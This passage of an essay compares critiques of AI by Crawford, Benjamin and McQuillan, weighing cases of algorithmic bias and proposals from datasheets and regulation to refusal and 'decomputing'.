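The book's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". By "not artificial" Crawford means that AI is made from minerals, fuel and human work, even though the word "cloud" suggests something immaterial. This is an odd use of "artificial", since a cathedral is artificial and also took materials and human work to build. By "not intelligent" she means that a model cannot discern anything without large datasets or predefined rules and rewards. In an interview excerpted in MediaWell's *Stop talking about AI ethics. It’s time to talk about power* (2021), she describes such systems as "statistical analysis at scale".

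Crawford opens *Atlas of AI* with Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous around 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny changes in the questioner's posture and breathing, and that he rarely answered correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer. The story is a good warning about tests that contain cues, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody had a finished proof from which to give them cues. Crawford's claim about intelligence has therefore aged badly, but her claim about materials has not, because a model uses the same electricity whether or not people consider it intelligent.

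Crawford and McQuillan both discuss labour and the state, but from opposite starting points. Crawford asks of any system "what is being optimized, and for whom, and who gets to decide". On her account, a work rate set by an algorithm would be just as cruel if a manager had set it with a stopwatch. McQuillan would ask the same questions, but he also thinks that optimisation itself encourages a harmful way of seeing people.

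The two critiques therefore apply to different systems. A welfare office could run its fraud model on an ordinary laptop with very little power, so almost nothing Crawford writes about mines and power stations would count against it. A gas-powered data centre used to design vaccines would trouble her a good deal, even though it sorted nobody. McQuillan tries to join the two kinds of criticism in *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), where he describes the data-centre boom as both a seizure of energy and the work of "an aggressive and misogynist technopolitics". The second description is a claim about motives, so figures for energy use can neither confirm nor refute it.

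### The New Jim Code

Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) is about who suffers when technology sorts people. Her term "New Jim Code" adapts the title of Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment, *The New Jim Crow*, which refers to the segregation laws of the American South. Benjamin applies the term to new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but are promoted and seen as more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of the past. The reputation for neutrality matters as much as the unequal result, because people who would suspect a clerk of prejudice may trust a score. She distinguishes four forms of the New Jim Code.

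Engineered inequity is technology that amplifies social hierarchies. Benjamin's example is Beauty AI, a 2016 contest in which algorithms judged selfies. They picked 44 winners, nearly all white and only one with dark skin. The organisers admitted their training photographs included too few people of colour. Nobody had to intend the result, and Benjamin argues that racism doesn't require intent.

Default discrimination happens when designers ignore social divisions and so build them into technology. Google Maps once read the X in "Malcolm X Boulevard" as a Roman numeral and directed a driver to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". Benjamin treats even trivial glitches like this as signs of who was involved in choosing the software's rules.

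The term "coded exposure" covers technology that fails to detect some people or makes them too visible. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which helped it photograph dark skin. South Africa's apartheid government used Polaroid equipment for the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go.

Technological benevolence is a supposed fix that extends the problem. Officials offer electronic ankle monitors as a humane alternative to jail, but the monitors put wearers under surveillance at home, and wearers often have to pay for them.

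The scheme's weakness is that it groups together cases with different faults. Better photographs would have helped the beauty contest, and a small change to the code would have corrected the street name. The Polaroid camera worked properly, and the wrong lay in how the government used it. The ankle monitor mainly raises the question of who should be in custody at all. An engineer who learns that a product belongs to the New Jim Code still doesn't know whether to change the data, rewrite the software or refuse the customer.

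Benjamin can reply that fixing one fault often leads to another, and IBM's attempt to improve face recognition supports her. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems, including IBM's, made far more errors on darker-skinned women. IBM responded by compiling a dataset of a million faces from the photo site Flickr. It measured their noses and brows, and dropped anyone whom its hired labellers couldn't mark as male or female. Crawford compares this to the work of Samuel Morton, who measured skulls in the nineteenth century by filling them with lead shot, to rank races. The comparison is harsh, since IBM was trying to reduce errors rather than rank people. Benjamin has the more practical worry that a system that recognises Black faces better also helps police track Black people. But American police have arrested innocent Black men after false matches, so accuracy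 also protects people.

### Why deleting race is not enough

Removing race from the data is the simplest repair, but it fails. A review of Crawford's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives an example of the New Jim Code that shows why: credit software that reproduces redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods.

In a hypothetical segregated city, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply to a bank for loans. Of the Black applicants, 900 live in the east and 100 in the west, while 100 of the white applicants live in the east and 900 in the west. The bank removes race from its data but keeps postcodes, and trains a model on past decisions in which its staff turned down most people from the east. If the model approves 30% of applicants from the east and 70% from the west, it approves 340 Black applicants and 660 white ones.

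Deleting the postcode helps only until the model picks up another proxy for race. Crawford describes a similar problem with gender at Amazon. From 2014, its engineers trained a hiring model on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down any that contained the word "women". The engineers removed the explicit references to gender, but the model still favoured men because of how men worded their résumés, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. The outcome a model is trained to predict can also reflect race, as when a health-care algorithm used past spending to measure need. A bank that has no record of race can't easily find out that it is approving white applicants at nearly twice the rate.

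This makes Benjamin's diagnosis easier to test than McQuillan's. An auditor can compare approvals by race, but no audit of a model would show that it leads to fascism. Benjamin analyzes AI through anti-Black racism in the United States, and McQuillan through European fascism, austerity and borders. She explains especially well why errors keep affecting people who have already suffered discrimination. His account better explains errors that affect people without that history, like the dog owners whom NarxCare marked as risky.

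Benjamin and McQuillan also disagree about what technology contributes. "Technology is not creating the problems," Benjamin said in a lecture reported in Bowdoin's *Ruha Benjamin Reimagines Technology, Shares Ideas for Dismantling Discriminatory Design* (2023). In her view, it reflects, amplifies and often hides existing inequalities. McQuillan agrees that technology amplifies them, but he blames the mathematics more than she does.

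### The AI elite and the word "fascism"

Since 2024 Benjamin has written more about the people who build AI. *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (Benjamin, 2024) starts from her 2016 talk "Are Robots Racist?", and her later lectures turn to the billionaires who present themselves as guardians of the future. In a Harvard lecture quoted in The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’*, she argues that people who come to believe AGI is possible, imminent and dangerous may entrust their fate to those promising to manage it. "Hype and doom", she says, are "two sides of the same Bitcoin". Her argument is close to Gebru and Torres's case against TESCREAL. It applies to executives who warn of catastrophe while raising money, but not to people like Yudkowsky, who want the research to stop.

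Benjamin's other theme is imagination, the subject of her 2024 book *Imagination: A Manifesto*. In an interview with IHU Unisinos (2024), she complains that people are told that free public transport and health care for all are impossible, but that going to Mars or building AGI is realistic. McQuillan makes a similar complaint when he writes of "AI realism", which HASTAC Commons' *On Tools and Ploughshares* explains as a condition in which no alternative to AI is conceivable. Neither shows that free public transport would be affordable, but they are right that investors' enthusiasm determines which expensive projects are taken seriously.

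Neither Crawford nor Benjamin seems to use the word "fascism" for this. Crawford speaks of extraction, and of "digital colonialism" when discussing a proposed American rule that would let officials inspect large clusters of US chips abroad. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* borrows her term "metabolic media", for AI that consumes its own output along with energy and water, but "late fascism" is not her term. Like McQuillan, though, she draws on Achille Mbembe, taking up his call for a new critique of technology that connects capitalism, computation and control.

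Benjamin came closest to McQuillan in May 2026. *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a speech in which she said the problem was less a few discriminatory technologies than "a fundamentally corrupt ideology of power and governance". But when Hendrix asked how long was left to save democracy, Benjamin warned against longing for an earlier period, because what people call democracy often "wasn't serving the vast majority of people anyway". Calling something fascism usually implies a break with normal politics, but Jim Crow was normal politics in the American South for most of a century, and elected legislatures wrote its laws.

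## What each critic would do about AI

Of the five writers, only McQuillan wants to end AI as such. Gebru and Bender's remedies are the most conventional, and some of them predate the quarrel with Google. In 2018 Gebru and several colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components, that records who collected the data, how they did it and what it is suitable for. Bender and Batya Friedman proposed much the same for language datasets. *Stochastic Parrots* added that developers should budget for documentation from the start and collect no more data than they can document. This rule would have ruled out today's chatbots, because nobody can properly document the trillions of words needed to build them.

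Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors replied to the pause letter of March 2023 within days. They wanted "regulation that enforces transparency", which would require companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. Part of this is now law in the European Union, where the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, though a summary is much less detailed than a datasheet.

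In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also advise people who have no say over the law. Before accepting a product, they should ask what it automates, what its inputs and outputs are, how it was tested, and who will be harmed if it fails. They can refuse it, mock the sales talk, and bargain over it through a union. Because this advice treats refusal as a case-by-case decision, it leaves room for a narrow tool that does one job well.

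Crawford ends *Atlas of AI* by calling for a politics of refusal. She wants people to ask why AI should be used in a given setting, rather than accept it just because it can be used there. Her examples are past campaigns against face recognition, predictive policing and the algorithmic grading of students. She compares "democratising" AI to democratising weapons manufacture in the service of peace. In 2021 she also called for legal regulation of software marketed as able to read emotions, so she evidently thinks refusal and regulation are compatible. Individual refusals, however, have limited reach. A hospital that turns down a chatbot protects its own patients, but it does nothing for the tin divers of Bangka unless total demand for electronics falls.

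### From people's councils to decomputing

In 2018 McQuillan was closer to reform than he is now. He wrote that machine-learning methods were not inherently bad, and that people's councils could reclaim them. Each council would be a face-to-face assembly, modelled on ancient Athens, where the people a system affects would have an equal say. Councils dealing with the same subject, such as borders or social care, would form regional councils and send them deputies whom they could recall. One of his precedents was the patients' council, through which users of psychiatric services got their accounts heard alongside those of the professionals. These councils changed how hospitals treated people without abolishing psychiatry.

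In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) was still looking for ways machine learning could be "reclaimed for the purposes of non-fascist living". In *Why We Must Resist AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he says that *Resisting AI* began as a contract to write "AI for Good". He changed his mind as he worked out what the technology did and concluded that "this is an austerity machine". By the time of the interview, he was calling himself "a rejectionist or an abolitionist".

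McQuillan argues in *Resisting AI* that ethical principles, legal regulation, technical fixes and human oversight have "little traction" on the harm AI does. In the essay adapted from the book, he adds that AI governance "accepts a priori what we're already being subjected to". Regulators discuss how to run a system without anyone asking whether it should run at all. He also distrusts the people who would do the governing, and complains in the podcast that responsible experts propose to manage AI for everyone else, when equally responsible authorities run the borders where migrants die.

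The first complaint fits much of corporate ethics, but it is too sweeping about law. The AI Act bans some uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring and predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. These bans are also a form of governance, and they start from the question he says regulators never ask.

McQuillan also criticises "sovereign AI", the plan to free European countries from American suppliers by building their own systems. He argues that it has the same problems, because European states are as centralised as the American agencies that DOGE took over. He adds that the far right supports it because it suits their nationalism, and in *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* he says that the push for digital sovereignty helps technofascism. He is right that a fraud model on a Dutch server ranks claimants just as an American one would. But far-right support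 is poor evidence against a policy that parties of the centre and left also back. And if the American government is as dangerous as he says, a European hospital has a strong reason not to depend on companies that Washington can pressure.

McQuillan's own programme is decomputing, which *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* describes as refusing dependence on large-scale infrastructure, preferring democratic decisions made by people who know each other to automation, and treating resources as a commons instead of as data assets. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), he says that decomputing starts with refusing more data centres for AI, and that no political party will help. He keeps the councils, and now suggests that they might grow out of union branches or parent-teacher associations. They would judge a technology by questions such as how it affects relations between people. He takes these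 questions from Andrea Vetter's work on "convivial" tools, Ivan Illich's term for tools that leave people free to run their own lives. In his lecture *Decomputing as Resistance*, McQuillan also wants the councils to make a future "computationally-assisted coup d'etat" impossible.

In the hypothetical welfare office, claimants and staff would decide together whether to look for fraud at all before anyone discussed error rates. McQuillan says much less about what happens if they disagree, or if a council of all the town's residents votes for the fraud model, as it well might. He would probably answer that the people most affected should decide, but then whoever chooses who belongs to that group would largely determine the result.

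### Two meanings of abolition

McQuillan's abolition leaves room for computers. "We already have all the computing we need," he writes, and the task is to turn it into "a machinery of the commons". Near the end of *Resisting AI*, he even offers AI a place in a better society if it will "replace optimization with commonization". Nathan Schneider notes in his review of the book that McQuillan says little about what such technology would do, beyond mentioning care, government by assembly, and Project Cybersyn, a computer system for coordinating industry in Salvador Allende's Chile. *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, a ResearchPod interview about the book, also presents the aim as restructuring AI "from the ground up".

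McQuillan's proposals seem to leave less room for machine learning. He extends his case to any later system that offers "statistical optimization as a solution to social problems", and optimisation is essential to machine learning. The alternative infrastructures he names in 2025, energy cooperatives and mutual aid, need very little machine learning.

Benjamin uses the word "abolition" differently. She wants to abolish prisons and the racial order behind them, and she is willing to use software to do it. *Race After Technology* describes Appolition, an app launched in 2017 that rounded up users' purchases and put the spare change towards bail for people in jail. She contrasts it with Promise, a start-up whose app monitored people after their release. Her abolitionist tools also include a map that applies predictive policing to white-collar crime in financial districts, and independent audits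 of algorithms.

Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition*, take Benjamin's sense of the word further than she does. They are designing a language-model system for practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, as an alternative to punishment. They interviewed nine practitioners, then held a "dreaming session" with six of them to imagine tools for mediating a conflict. From these discussions they drew up tests for a model's answers, such as whether it avoids words like "punishment" and "should" and whether it prompts the practitioner to notice their own bias. Raters will compare pairs of answers and score each value on a five-point scale, and the team will choose the simplest model that does well enough.

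The project has a plan but no results yet. A model could also avoid the word "should" and still give bad advice to two people in a dispute. Still, the project comes surprisingly close to a people's council, since the users set the terms and were first asked what they felt comfortable using technology for. McQuillan could accept all this and still object to the data centre that runs the model.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

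McQuillan's case for abolition depends heavily on whether people can fix a harmful system. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), gives the best evidence that they can. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It left out race and scored patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, the researchers compared how ill patients with the same score were.

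At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Because the algorithm used predicted costs as a measure of health, it scored Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

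The researchers' repair was to change what the model predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model was trained to predict cost, and 27% when it was trained to predict active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

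In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin argued that less is spent on Black patients because they are valued less, and that a hospital that attributes the gap to patients' lack of trust should ask whether it has been trustworthy. The new target does not address this. The algorithm would no longer treat neglect as a sign of health, but the hospital would still spend less on Black patients outside the programme.

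This is a serious problem for McQuillan. The repaired model still optimises, ranks people, draws a boundary and rations places, yet many very ill people get help that they didn't get under the old model. But the case was unusually easy, because hardly anyone objects to extra care for the sick and the hospital already had a better measure of need in its records.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

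McQuillan describes SyRI, a Dutch system that compared people with profiles of earlier fraudsters. For example, high water use might suggest that someone claiming benefits as a single person had a partner at home. The authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, and a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 on human-rights grounds. In a separate scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

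Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could fairly use a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025, after the city gave them unusual access. The model, Smart Check, learned from about 3,400 past investigations and scored new applications on 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender. When the developers tested it, they found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. They then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the gap narrowed.

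In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The city abandoned it after spending about half a million euros.

Amsterdam had no equivalent of the count of chronic illnesses. A city knows about fraud only where somebody has investigated, so investigators' past choices shape what the model learns to predict. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. McQuillan pointed this out in 2018, using the example of an American algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among people with a score of 7, about 60% of both Black and white defendants reoffended, which looks fair. But among those who did not reoffend, 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants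 had been rated medium or high risk. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both measures, so somebody has to choose which to prioritise.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare claimants and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check before the pilot. Its members objected to a system that treated people asking for help as suspects, not to how the model was weighted. The city ran the pilot anyway, then dropped the project because the results were poor. If the results had been good, Amsterdam might well have kept the model over the claimants' objections, and this is the strongest support in either case for McQuillan's complaint about governance. But caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate after the model was dropped, and their biases are harder to measure than a program's.

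### Assemblies, unions and data centres

McQuillan puts his hopes in assemblies because he expects little of parties, regulators and courts. Schneider is sympathetic to the book but calls the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager". None of note formed against ChatGPT. He says the closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was won by a traditional union. After nearly five months, the studios agreed that they could not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it. Writers may still choose to use it if the studio consents, so the union won control over how AI is used at work rather than a ban on it.

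McQuillan's own precedents support Schneider's argument more than his. In 1976, shop stewards (union representatives) at Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan to make heat pumps and wind turbines instead of weapons, but management rejected it. Civil-rights groups and the largest Dutch union federation took part in the court case that ended SyRI. The Australian government dropped Robodebt, a scheme that raised false welfare debts, in 2020, after conceding in court the year before that such a debt was unlawful. McQuillan credits a grassroots campaign and an eventual public inquiry with halting the scheme, but the campaign needed a court, and the inquiry, a royal commission, was set up only after the scheme was dropped. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) likewise covers both organisations that chose to abandon harmful algorithms and organisations that the law compelled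 to do so.

Local campaigns against data centres come closer to what McQuillan wants. He urges people to fight them through direct democracy instead of "fruitlessly appealing to existing authorities". But an assembly of residents can't refuse planning permission itself, so it has to win over a planning authority, a court or the voters in an official ballot, and then rely on those existing authorities to enforce the result. McQuillan himself reports in the 2025 article that the Labour government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, which lets ministers override local planning objections.

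Many opponents of data centres have reasons other than McQuillan's, such as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In West London, he notes, data centres took so much of the grid's capacity that the Greater London Authority temporarily banned new housing developments. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills can still use ChatGPT. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, argue that the possibility of data centres in space exposes the weakness of resistance based only on nearby material effects. A company can also get around such resistance by building in the next county, or by paying for its own power and recycling its water, and the same model will still score the same claimants.

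### What refusal would cost

Refusing AI also means giving up whatever good it does. A hospital that refused every algorithm would avoid the biased one that ranks patients for extra care, but it would also lose the repaired version, which moves very ill Black patients up the list. How much it would lose depends on how well doctors would choose the patients themselves.

In 2023, McQuillan called the benefits speculative and the harms "empirically demonstrated". In the health-care case, though, Obermeyer and colleagues measured both the harm and the improvement. McQuillan's evidence about schools, in the 2025 article, is a letter from students who walked out over an online learning platform in 2018 and said they were learning almost nothing. The letter is worth hearing, but it is little evidence about newer programs. His better reply, in the same article, is that pushing AI into schools and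 hospitals without paying for more teachers and doctors is structural violence. To answer that, somebody would have to compare what the program achieves with what the same money would achieve if spent on staff.

A hospital could use the repaired algorithm without large data centres, since a model of that kind can run on ordinary computers, but McQuillan's objection to optimisation would still apply to it. Giving up large data centres altogether would rule out work that needs the largest models, such as the Navier–Stokes proof.
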